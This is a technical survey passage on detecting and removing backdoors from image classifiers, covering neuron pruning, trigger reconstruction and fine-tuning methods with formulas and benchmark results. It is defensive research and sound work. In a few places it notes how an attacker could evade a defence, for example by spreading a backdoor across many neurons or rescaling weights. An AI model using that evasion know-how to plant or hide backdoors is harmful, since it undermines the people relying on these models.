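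Zheng and colleagues measured how much each neuron's activation changes when the trigger is added to an input. They did this in a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, which they had backdoored with a small patch (the BadNets attack of Gu and colleagues). In some layers, the change was far larger for a few neurons than for the rest. They used the measure only for research, since a defender doesn't have the trigger. Even with the trigger, it would be an imperfect guide to which neurons to prune, because a neuron can respond strongly to the trigger without affecting later layers.

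### Neural Cleanse (2019)

The most direct substitute for the missing trigger is a reconstruction of it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, start from the observation that a backdoor is a shortcut. A small patch is enough to turn any image into the target class, whereas turning every image into some other class takes a much larger change. They describe an image with a trigger as

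$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is a pattern of colours and the mask $m$ sets, for each pixel and on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the pattern replaces the original. For a suspected target class $y_t$, they search for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell(y_t, f(x')) + \lambda |m|$$

The first term is small when the network $f$ assigns the altered images to $y_t$, and the second is small when the mask covers few pixels.

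1. Solve this problem for every class, adjusting $\lambda$ so that the pattern sends more than 99 per cent of clean images to that class.
2. Compare the sizes of the masks. A class is suspicious if its mask is unusually small, by a standard outlier test.
3. Add the suspicious class's pattern to clean images and rank the neurons of one layer by how much their activations rise.
4. Prune from the top of this list until the network no longer responds to the reconstructed trigger.

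Unlike fine-pruning, this method gives the defender a stopping signal based on the backdoor itself. Wang and colleagues tested it on a network that classifies 43 German traffic signs, with a small white square as the trigger. Pruning about 30 per cent of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut the attack success rate from 97 per cent to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The top 1 per cent of neurons were enough to keep the backdoor working when all the others were silenced, but removing it took much more pruning because lower-ranked neurons could also keep it working.

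The choice of layer mattered too. Pruning a face recogniser's second-to-last layer, which had only 160 neurons, reduced ASR to 1.6 per cent but lowered accuracy from 97.6 to 81.4 per cent. Pruning the last convolutional layer brought ASR below 1 per cent in all four networks with a BadNets trigger. This required removing at most 8 per cent of the neurons and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points.

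Wang and colleagues reconstructed triggers from the full training sets but found that test images gave similar results. Searching for a trigger took 14.6 seconds per class on a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, or 5.2 hours in total. Dropping unpromising classes early reduced the total to 1.3 hours.

The method fails when the reconstructed trigger activates different neurons from the real one. This happened with the Trojan attack, where the attacker designs the trigger to activate chosen neurons. In one face recogniser attacked this way, pruning 30 per cent of the neurons reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1 per cent, but the original trigger still worked 87.3 per cent of the time. A defender who used the reconstructed trigger's success rate to decide when to stop pruning would have thought the repair had nearly succeeded. The reconstructed trigger had less than a tenth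 of the original's area and activated the relevant neurons about half as strongly.

Large triggers cause problems earlier, at the detection step. In the traffic-sign images, a square trigger larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, no longer stood out from the patterns for ordinary classes. Detection also became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoor. The formula assumes one fixed pattern, so it does not fit a trigger that differs from image to image.

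### Adversarial Neuron Pruning (2021)

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, did without a trigger. They left the images clean and disturbed the neurons instead. If a neuron receives the signals $h$ through weights $w$ and has bias $b$, its disturbed output is

$$\phi\big((1+\delta)\,w \cdot h + (1+\xi)\,b\big)$$

where $\delta$ and $\xi$ may each be anything from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Wu and Wang chose the disturbances of all neurons together so as to raise the network's error on clean images as much as possible.

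Of three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the two with backdoors made more errors than the ordinary one under the same budget. In most of these errors, the backdoored networks predicted the attacker's target class, although none of the images contained the trigger.

Wu and Wang explain this by supposing that the backdoor neuron is dormant on clean inputs and that a modest disturbance activates it. Suppose $w \cdot h = -1$ and $b = 0.8$. The sum is −0.2, so a ReLU neuron outputs zero. With a budget of 0.4, the disturbance can shrink the first term to −0.6 and raise the second to 1.12. The sum is then 0.52, so the neuron fires and later layers respond as if the trigger were present. If both terms were well below zero, this would not activate the neuron, although disturbances in earlier layers could still change the signals it receives.

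To turn this into a pruning rule, Wu and Wang give every neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 and solve

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\,\xi \in [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss on clean images, $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's value. The first term penalises masks that reduce accuracy on clean images, and the second penalises masks that leave the network easy to mislead by disturbing its neurons. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

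1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images, start from a random disturbance and move it one step in the direction that raises the loss, keeping it within the budget.
3. Move the mask values one step in the direction that lowers the whole expression.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 2,000 times in the original experiments.
5. Prune every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2. There is no fine-tuning.

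Many networks contain batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output and can cancel out the disturbance. In those networks, Wu and Wang disturb and mask the batch normalization parameters instead.

### A layer in which the two rankings disagree

A hypothetical layer shows why sensitivity and activation can pick different neurons to prune. Suppose five ReLU neurons determine a margin, the target person's score minus the correct person's score. The network misclassifies a face when the margin is positive. Each neuron adds its activation times an outgoing weight $v$ to the margin. With a budget of 0.4, a disturbance can move the sum $w \cdot h + b$ by up to $0.4\,(|w \cdot h| + |b|)$. The figures are for a typical clean face.

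| Neuron | $w \cdot h$ | $b$ | Activation | $v$ | Contribution to margin | Largest push towards target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | +1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −4 | −2.0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 | +3 | +1.8 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −1 | −1.0 | 0.40 |

The contributions add up to −1.3, so the network classifies the input correctly. Neuron 4 carries the backdoor. The sunglasses raise its activation from 0.6 to 2.4, which adds 5.4 to the margin and makes the network predict the target.

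A defender who ranks neurons by activation prunes neurons 1 and 2 without harm. Pruning neuron 3 as well would raise the margin to +0.8, and the network would misclassify clean faces, so the defender stops after neuron 2. This leaves the backdoor intact.

Disturbing all five neurons adds 2.92 and raises the margin to +1.62, so the network classifies a face as the target even without sunglasses. Neuron 4 contributes most to this increase. Pruning it alone gives a margin of −3.1 on clean faces, and the worst disturbance of the remaining neurons raises this only to −1.86. Neuron 3 is the next most sensitive, but the first term of the objective keeps it from being pruned, because the network misclassifies some clean faces without it.

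The example also suggests that an attacker might evade the method by spreading neuron 4's function across many neurons. If thirty neurons replaced it, each with a thirtieth of its outgoing weight, each would push by only 0.056, hardly more than neuron 2.

### Results and settings in 2021

Wu and Wang tested the method on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images, 1 per cent of the training set. Across six attacks, it lowered average ASR from about 98 per cent to 1.2 per cent and clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-pruning left an average ASR of 21 per cent in the same tests. The method took about four minutes, compared with 24 for their implementation of fine-pruning. When they trained the mask without disturbance, no mask value came near zero.

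The settings affected the results more than these averages suggest. The table shows results for a blended trigger, which covers the whole image faintly. "Steps" is the number of moves used to find each disturbance.

| Budget | Steps | Neurons pruned | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 93.6% | 65.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 92.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 93.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 94.3% | 31.3% |

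Increasing either the budget or the number of steps can improve a weak search, but increasing both made the result worse. Wu and Wang explain that too many neurons then look suspicious, and the method can no longer tell which belong to the backdoor. A defender can't detect this problem from clean accuracy, since nearly a third of attacks still worked at the setting with the highest accuracy. Wu and Wang suggest that defenders tune the method on a backdoor they create themselves, whose trigger they know, which helps if the unknown backdoor behaves similarly.

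The method is least effective when the attacker trains the backdoor to use the same features as clean images. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, tested it against such an attack, called feature collision. The method pruned 199 neurons, more than for any of the other 11 attacks in their study. This lowered accuracy from 95 to 82 per cent but still left ASR at 75 per cent.

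### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (2023)

Li and colleagues' own method deliberately damages the network's ordinary abilities, then tries to restore them and identifies the neurons that hinder this. It needs a small set of labelled clean images, again 500 in most of their tests.

1. Unlearn. Change the weights $\theta$ so as to raise the loss on the clean images, and stop when accuracy on them falls to the level of guessing. Call the damaged weights $\hat\theta$.
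2. Recover. Freeze $\hat\theta$, give each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, and choose the mask that lowers the loss on the same images:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} L(m \odot \hat\theta)$$

3. Prune. Go back to the original weights $\theta$ and remove the neurons with the lowest mask values, as many as clean accuracy allows.

Unlearning on clean images mainly damages the network's ability to classify clean images, so the backdoor survives largely intact. Li and colleagues found that the damaged network tends to assign every clean image to the attacker's target class, so the defender can also identify the target. In their account, the recovery step reuses backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features, which lowers those neurons' mask values. The mask can only turn neurons down, so a simpler explanation may be that turning down the neurons that favour the target class is an easy way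 to lower the loss when the network assigns every image to that class.

Unlearning changes individual weights, but recovery must be limited to scaling whole neurons. If recovery could also change individual weights, it would reverse the damage without identifying which neurons to prune. Li and colleagues confirmed this by trying other combinations of weight-level and neuron-level steps, and also found that recovery without unlearning does not lower ASR.

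Across 12 attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, this pruning method reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 96 to 5 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5 to 92.2 per cent. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an average ASR of 14 per cent, and fine-pruning left 56 per cent. Against BadNets, the method needed to remove 41 neurons, compared with 94 for Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Against feature collision, it reduced ASR to 1.8 per cent.

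Li and colleagues report that when the attacker has poisoned 1 per cent of the training data or less, the backdoor is harder to distinguish from clean features and the pruning becomes inaccurate. On EfficientNet, a lightweight design, the method loses too much accuracy before it removes the backdoor. Using more clean data can also make the results worse. With 5,000 images instead of 500, clean accuracy after pruning fell below 30 per cent for some attacks. Li and colleagues think this happens because triggers that cover the whole image resemble clean features, so more thorough unlearning leads the method to prune clean neurons by accident.

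### Channel-Lipschitz pruning (2022)

A defender with no clean images at all can still inspect the weights. Zheng and colleagues reasoned that if a small trigger produces a large change in a neuron, that neuron must be very sensitive to its input. The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ measures this sensitivity. It is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It follows that a neuron's trigger-activated change cannot exceed its Lipschitz constant times the average size of the trigger.

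Computing the constant exactly is hard, but the weights give an upper limit. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$,

$$L_k^{(l)} \le \|w_k^{(l)}\| \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)})$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ are the neuron's incoming weights and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the greatest factor by which the weights of layer $i$ can stretch a signal. All neurons in a layer share the same product, so the defender only needs to compare their own incoming weights.

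1. Merge each batch-normalization step into the weights before it.
2. Compute the stretching factor of each neuron's incoming weights.
3. Find the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of these factors within each layer.
4. Prune every neuron whose factor exceeds $\mu + u s$.

Zheng and colleagues set $u$ to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, average ASR fell from 98.7 to 2.8 per cent and accuracy from 94.0 to 93.4 per cent. On Tiny ImageNet, ASR fell from 97.5 to 1.9 per cent and accuracy by 1 percentage point. The whole procedure took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

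The threshold still depends on choosing $u$, and the best value varies with the network design. It was about 9 for VGG-16, while values of 3 to 4 suited most others. A defender with no images cannot measure accuracy, so cannot tell when the value is wrong.

A low Lipschitz constant rules out a strong response to a small trigger, but a large one can still strongly activate a neuron of ordinary sensitivity. An attacker who can edit weights can also halve a ReLU neuron's score without changing the network's behaviour, by halving the neuron's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights. This raises the scores of the neurons it feeds, so the attacker would have to avoid creating a new outlier among them. Adversarial Neuron Pruning perturbs weights in proportion to their size, so the rescaling would not change a neuron's sensitivity to those perturbations.

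In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a clean-label attack had the narrowest range of safe thresholds, and at one poisoning rate its ASR was still 10 per cent after pruning. In Wu and Wang's tests, the same attack had the highest ASR after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, though only 4 per cent. These results fit Riaño and colleagues' explanation of why clean-label backdoors survive pruning. But another clean-label attack, which adds a faint wave pattern to the image, had the lowest ASR of the six attacks after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, at 0.3 per cent.

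### Invertible masks (2025)

A pruning mask can lower the attack success rate without finding the right neurons, for example by damaging the network in general. To check for this, *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* requires its mask to remove the backdoor and keep the ordinary task, and the mask's inverse to do the opposite.

A strict inverse, which removes exactly what the mask keeps, would leave too little of the network to work. The method therefore learns two numbers between 0 and 1 for each neuron, a mask value $a$ and a selection value $s$. These give the mask $a'$ and its inverse $\bar a'$:

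$$a' = \sigma\big(k(a - \tfrac12)\big) + s\,\sigma\big(k(\tfrac12 - a)\big)$$

$$\bar a' = \sigma\big(k(\tfrac12 - a)\big) + s\,\sigma\big(k(a - \tfrac12)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $k = 20$ makes the rise steep. Each neuron falls roughly into one of three groups.

| $s$ | $a$ | Mask | Inverse | Role of the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Above ½ | Keeps it | Removes it | Ordinary task |
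| Near 0 | Below ½ | Removes it | Keeps it | Backdoor |
| Near 1 | Any | Keeps it | Keeps it | Shared |

In the invented five-neuron layer, the correct mask removes neuron 4, and its inverse removes neurons 3 and 5. Both keep neurons 1 and 2. The inverse leaves a margin of +1.7, so the network classifies every clean face as the target, which is the expected result when the mask is correct. If the mask had wrongly removed neuron 3, its inverse would have removed neurons 4 and 5 and left a margin of −2.1. The network would then have classified clean faces correctly, showing that the mask was wrong.

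The defender has no triggered images, so the method has to make stand-ins.

1. Adjust $a$ and $s$ on clean images until the network with the mask agrees with the original network and the network with the inverse disagrees.
2. For each clean image, search for a change to the pixels that makes the original network change its answer and makes the network with the inverse give the same new answer. The inverse lacks the neurons for the ordinary task, so the search has to work mainly through shared and backdoor neurons.
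3. Adjust $a$ and $s$ so that the network with the mask classifies the altered images as the original network classified them before the alteration, while the alterations still fool the network with the inverse.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

To compare two networks' answers, the method takes the dot product of their class probabilities, $\langle q, r \rangle = \sum_c q_c r_c$, which is close to 1 when both are confident of the same class. If $p$ and $\hat p$ are the original network's answers to the clean and altered image, and $\hat p_{\text{inv}}$ is the answer of the network with the inverse to the altered image, step 2 minimises

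$$-\log\big(1 - \langle \hat p, p \rangle\big) - \log \langle \hat p, \hat p_{\text{inv}} \rangle$$

How well the check works therefore depends on the stand-ins. ASR after pruning was lower when the model assigned more of the altered images to the attacker's target class, and in most cases their share was above chance. The defender cannot measure that share without knowing the target, though an unexplained concentration in one class would be a useful hint. Step 1 also matters for difficult backdoors. Skipping it raised the final ASR from 1 to 56 per cent on traffic signs with the input-aware attack, which computes a different trigger for each image.

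### How the older methods fared in 2025

The same paper tested invertible masks and nine other repairs on eight attacks, four network designs, three datasets and three poisoning rates, 288 cases in all. The other nine repairs did not include Neural Cleanse or channel-Lipschitz pruning. The table gives medians in per cent. Accuracy loss is relative to accuracy before the repair. Recovery shortfall, defined earlier, is ideally zero.

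| Clean images per class | Method | Accuracy loss | ASR | Recovery shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fine-pruning | 3.2 | 29.5 | 66.5 |
| 2 | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 0.0 | 51.4 | 65.8 |
| 2 | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 0.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| 2 | Invertible masks | 17.3 | 5.6 | 38.9 |
| 10 | Fine-pruning | 6.2 | 6.0 | 56.1 |
| 10 | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 0.0 | 25.2 | 58.5 |
| 10 | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 0.0 | 80.6 | 93.3 |
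| 10 | Invertible masks | 9.8 | 4.7 | 28.5 |
| 100 | Fine-pruning | 0.4 | 12.4 | 36.7 |
| 100 | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 0.0 | 16.7 | 56.9 |
| 100 | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 0.0 | 80.6 | 89.6 |
| 100 | Invertible masks | 6.5 | 4.2 | 21.2 |

Fine-pruning, published in 2018, had a lower median ASR than both of its successors at every amount of data, though it has the advantage of a fine-tuning step, which they lack. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning also did far worse than in 2023, when it left an average ASR of 5 per cent with 50 images per class. Here its median ASR was about 81 per cent with either 10 or 100 images per class, and its accuracy loss was zero, which suggests that it often pruned too little to have much effect.

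The method's known weaknesses with EfficientNet and at a 1 per cent poisoning rate explain much of the median ASR of 81 per cent, but not all of it. EfficientNet was one of four designs and 1 per cent was one of three poisoning rates, so exactly half of the 288 cases involve at least one of them. Even if the method had failed completely in all of those, the median could not reach 81 per cent without a high ASR in at least one other case.

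The developers of the winning method ran this comparison, and the favourable results from 2021 to 2023 also came from the developers of the methods tested. In the 2021 to 2023 work, Wu and Wang, Zheng and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all ran fine-pruning on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images, but measured very different ASRs after the repair. These differences show how much the details of a test can matter.

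| Attack | Wu and Wang | Zheng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 3% | 15% |
| Blended trigger | 65% | 3% | 68% |
| Clean-label | 3% | 93% | 24% |

Differences this large make it unsafe to rank methods by comparing numbers across papers. The 2025 tests at least compared every method on the same range of backdoored networks, a wider range than in the earlier papers.

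Invertible masks also have weaknesses. On ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with larger photographs than the other datasets, BadNets still succeeded 92 per cent of the time after a repair with one image per class, and 63 per cent with 100. The success rates of the two other attacks in that test fell below 5 per cent. The results also depend on how strongly the method penalises the selection values. For the input-aware attack on traffic signs, ASR was 1 per cent at the default setting, 52 per cent at 1.5 times the default and 88 per cent at twice the default. Clean accuracy differed by less than 2 points between these settings.

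The method also lost more clean accuracy than the other pruning methods, a relative 17 per cent with two images per class. Losses in particular classes can be worse than the average. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song et al., 2026) describes a repair that reduced ASR to 0.05 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and slightly raised overall accuracy, yet one class lost about 25 points. That repair retrained weights instead of pruning, but any stopping rule based on overall accuracy can miss such a loss. If a traffic-sign network has 43 equally common classes, losing one of them completely lowers overall accuracy by about 2.3 points, so a defender using the 4-point limit of 2018 could continue pruning after the network had lost its ability to recognise stop signs.

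## Making the fine-tuning stage remove the backdoor

Defenders usually fine-tune a pruned network to regain lost accuracy, but this can also restore the backdoor. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, used clean images to estimate how much the trigger changes each neuron's activation. They pruned the 20 per cent of neurons with the largest estimates and then fine-tuned the network on clean images. The table shows clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in per cent, for five of their 18 combinations of attack and dataset. The Lira attack learns a faint trigger.

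| Data and attack | Backdoored | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 93.8 / 100.0 | 88.9 / 37.7 | 93.7 / 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 94.0 / 100.0 | 90.3 / 69.9 | 93.6 / 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Lira | 94.3 / 100.0 | 90.3 / 87.6 | 93.8 / 26.0 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 95.1 / 100.0 | 94.5 / 0.3 | 95.1 / 98.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, blended trigger | 62.3 / 100.0 | 59.6 / 32.6 | 59.0 / 0.1 |

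Fine-tuning raised ASR by more than 20 points in five of the 18 combinations and lowered it by more than 15 points in six. Zhu, Wei and colleagues found similarly mixed results in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, using networks first treated with Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Fine-tuning raised ASR from 26 to 63 per cent for a smooth, low-frequency trigger, but lowered it from 97 to 0.1 per cent for the clean-label attack with a faint wave pattern.

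### How clean data can revive a backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues report the revival without explaining it. One possible cause is that clean images and the trigger activate some of the same neurons, so repairing the response to clean images also repairs the response to the trigger.

Suppose a network assigns an image to the attacker's target class when that class scores above 2. Two neurons, P and Q, each contribute their activation times an outgoing weight of 1.5 to that score. Clean images of the target class activate both neurons at 1.0, triggered images of other classes activate both at 1.2, and clean images of other classes activate neither.

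| | Score of a clean image of the target class | Score of a triggered image of another class |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 3.0, classified correctly | 3.6, attack succeeds |
| After pruning Q | 1.5, misclassified | 1.8, attack fails |
| After fine-tuning raises P's weight to 2.5 | 2.5, classified correctly | 3.0, attack succeeds |

Fine-tuning raised P's weight to correct the errors on clean images of the target class. Because it used only clean images, its loss did not penalise the return of the backdoor.

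This fits BadNets on CIFAR-10, where pruning lowered accuracy by 5 points and fine-tuning restored nearly all of that accuracy along with the backdoor. It fits the traffic-sign results less well, because pruning lowered accuracy there by only 0.6 points. But ASR depends only on which class scores highest, so it is near zero even if the backdoor's target class comes a close second on most images. A small change in the weights can then be enough to restore the backdoor. A low ASR after pruning therefore doesn't reliably predict a low ASR after fine-tuning.

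### FT-SAM

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to a CIFAR-10 network backdoored with a blended trigger. They used 5 per cent of the training images and trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. ASR fell only from 98 to 82 per cent, and the weights hardly changed. They attributed this to small gradients, because the network already classifies clean images well and so has a low loss on them. The gradients were also about the same size for neurons with a large trigger-activated change as for the rest.

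They also found that, across ten attacks, neurons in the last convolutional layer with a large trigger-activated change tended to have a large weight norm, the overall size of a neuron's incoming weights. Channel-Lipschitz pruning relies on a similar pattern but requires deciding which neurons count as outliers. FT-SAM instead fine-tunes all the neurons, changing large weights most.

It adapts sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a general training method that looks for weights that keep a low loss when they are changed slightly. A solution is sharp if a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply, and smooth if it doesn't.

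1. Take a batch of clean images and compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current weights $w$.
2. Compute the disturbance $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most, to a first approximation, within a budget $\rho$. For weight $i$ it is

$$\varepsilon_i = \rho\,\frac{w_i^2\, g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 g_j^2}}$$

3. Compute the gradient again at the disturbed weights $w + \varepsilon$.
4. Go back to $w$ and use the second gradient for the update, with learning rate $\eta$:

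$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w + \varepsilon)$$

5. Repeat with new batches.

Because the disturbance contains $w_i^2$, its size depends strongly on the size of the weight. If two weights of 2.0 and 0.5 have equal gradients, the first moves 16 times as far as the second. To a first approximation, the loss at the disturbed weights is

$$L(w + \varepsilon) \approx L(w) + \rho\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i g_i)^2}$$

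Ordinary fine-tuning lowers only the first term. The second falls when a large weight shrinks or when the loss becomes less sensitive to it. An attacker can evade channel-Lipschitz pruning by rescaling a neuron's weights, but this does not reduce the second term because each gradient changes by the opposite factor. The disturbance may also activate some dormant neurons, which ordinary fine-tuning misses.

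FT-SAM lowered weight norms overall, most of all in neurons with a large trigger-activated change. On CIFAR-10, using 2,500 images (5 per cent of the training set), it cut average ASR over ten attacks from 95.7 to 2.5 per cent, compared with 38.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was 92.1 per cent. On Tiny ImageNet, average ASR over eight attacks fell to 1.2 per cent, but accuracy fell from 56.4 to 52.2 per cent. Each FT-SAM update needs two gradient computations instead of one.

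FT-SAM also prevented the revivals that Zhu and colleagues had seen. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning, ASR for the low-frequency trigger was 4 per cent with FT-SAM, compared with 63 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. But pruning first could also weaken the defence. When they pruned dormant neurons, as fine-pruning does, and then ran FT-SAM, ASR was higher than with FT-SAM alone for six of eight attacks, and by 12 to 30 points for three of them.

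Other groups got conflicting results for FT-SAM on traffic signs. Iwahana and colleagues measured an average ASR of 34 per cent, with BadNets still succeeding every time. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, measured 3 per cent for BadNets on the same signs. Both groups poisoned 10 per cent of the data, so the gap must come from something else, such as the trigger or the settings.

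### Fisher-guided purification

Karim and colleagues start by measuring sharpness directly, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. This eigenvalue measures the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most. It was 20 for a CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor and 616 for one with a Trojan backdoor. They argue that training reaches a sharper solution when the network learns two tasks, one for clean images and one for triggered images.

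They also offer a proof, but it assumes that a small change to a few weights can make the network ignore the trigger. This assumption is close to what a defender wants to prove, so the measurements are better evidence.

Computing the Hessian at every step would be too expensive. Karim and colleagues replace it with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which needs only first derivatives. The sum of its diagonal, $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$, is the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to the correct class. Their method minimises

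$$L(\theta) + \eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F) + \frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_{ii}\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2$$

where $\theta$ are the current weights and $\bar\theta$ the backdoored ones. The constants $\eta_F$ and $\eta_r$ set the strength of the two penalties. The first penalty favours a smoother solution. The second holds a weight near its original value in proportion to $\bar F_{ii}$, a measure of how much clean images depend on it. The defender computes $\bar F$ once, on clean images, before fine-tuning.

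The fast version changes far fewer numbers. It factors each layer's weight matrix into singular vectors and singular values, then adjusts only the singular values. A layer with 256 output channels, 128 input channels and 5-by-5 filters has 819,200 weights but only 256 singular values. Changing one singular value generally alters the weights of many neurons in the layer, including neurons that are dormant on clean images.

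With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the fast version lowered the average ASR over 14 attacks from 99.3 to 3.5 per cent, and accuracy from 91.7 to 89.4 per cent. In the same tests, FT-SAM left an ASR of 5.0 per cent and an accuracy of 87.2 per cent. The fast version took 21 seconds on one RTX 3090 graphics card, while FT-SAM took 98. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the method lowered ASR by 95.4 points and accuracy by 2.4. The hardest attack to remove on CIFAR-10 used a trigger that combines ordinary features of existing classes, and it still had an ASR of 14.6 per cent after the repair.

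The smoothness penalty contributes less than the theory suggests. Across eight attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.5 per cent with the penalty and 4.6 per cent without it, so most of the reduction comes from fine-tuning the singular values. The second penalty raised accuracy by about 2.5 points.

Karim and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored network to be smooth. At the strongest setting, this training cut the ASR to 76 per cent before any repair, and the repair reduced it to 7 per cent. Accuracy fell from 91.7 to 85.7 per cent, a larger loss than usual. The researchers acknowledge that their method always loses some accuracy and does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

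### Distance-driven fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning can stop close to the backdoored weights because the loss on clean images is already low there. Distance-driven fine-tuning, or D3, makes moving away from those weights the objective. Song and colleagues describe it as a constrained optimization problem. In outline, it is

$$\max_w \|w - w_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(w) \le \tau$$

where $w_0$ are the backdoored weights, $L$ is the loss on clean images and $\tau$ is the highest loss the defender will accept. If $\tau$ is too close to the starting loss, the weights have little room to move. If it is too high, clean accuracy suffers.

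In Song and colleagues' CIFAR-100 example, repairing the model with D3 nearly eliminated the input-aware attack's backdoor but badly damaged one class, even though overall accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points over three repetitions.

A large change in the weights does not show that fine-tuning has removed a backdoor. For example, rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can move the network far from its starting point without changing its outputs. It also matters which weights move. Feature shift tuning, a related method, pushes the weights of the final classification layer away from their starting values. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, it left an average ASR of 40 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 36 per cent on traffic signs, and the BadNets attack still succeeded every time on both datasets.

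D3 and Fisher-guided purification both allow the most change in weights that matter least for clean accuracy, even though D3 rewards large changes to the weights and Fisher-guided purification penalises them. The Fisher penalty is weak for weights that clean images hardly use, while D3's limit on clean loss discourages large changes to the weights that clean images do use.

### Reconstructing the trigger's effect

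Iwahana and colleagues' own repair method estimates the trigger's effect and trains the network to answer correctly despite it. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger as a pattern of pixels, whereas this method works on the latent representation, the list of activations that enters the final classification layer. A trigger can change the answer only by changing these activations.

Let $\hat x_i$ be the latent representation of clean image $i$, and $w_k$ the final layer's weights for class $k$. For each class, the method finds the smallest single shift $s_k$ that would make the network assign every clean image to that class:

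$$\min_{s_k} \tfrac12\|s_k\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)\cdot(\hat x_i + s_k) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k$$

In a two-class example, the classes have weights $w_j = (1, 0)$ and $w_k = (0, 1)$, and two images of class $j$ have representations (3, 1) and (2, 1). Class $k$ scores 2 points less than class $j$ on the first image and 1 point less on the second. The smallest shift that closes both gaps is (−1, 1). It moves the first image to (2, 2), where the classes tie, and the second to (1, 2), where class $k$ scores higher.

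1. Solve this problem for every class. For each rival class, only the image with the largest gap matters, so ten classes need nine constraints each.
2. Compare the lengths of the shifts. Backdoor training makes the target class easy to reach, so its shift should be unusually short. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the method flags a class whose shift is more than 2 standard deviations below the mean. On Tiny ImageNet, the limit is 3.5.
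3. Fine-tune the network to classify the clean images correctly both as they are and with the flagged shift $s_p$ added:

$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_i \Big[\ell\big(\hat x_i,\, y_i\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\hat x_i + s_p,\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss for a representation and its true class $y_i$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the shifted images. The shift closely resembled the true trigger-activated change, and the method flagged the right class for all six attacks on all three datasets.

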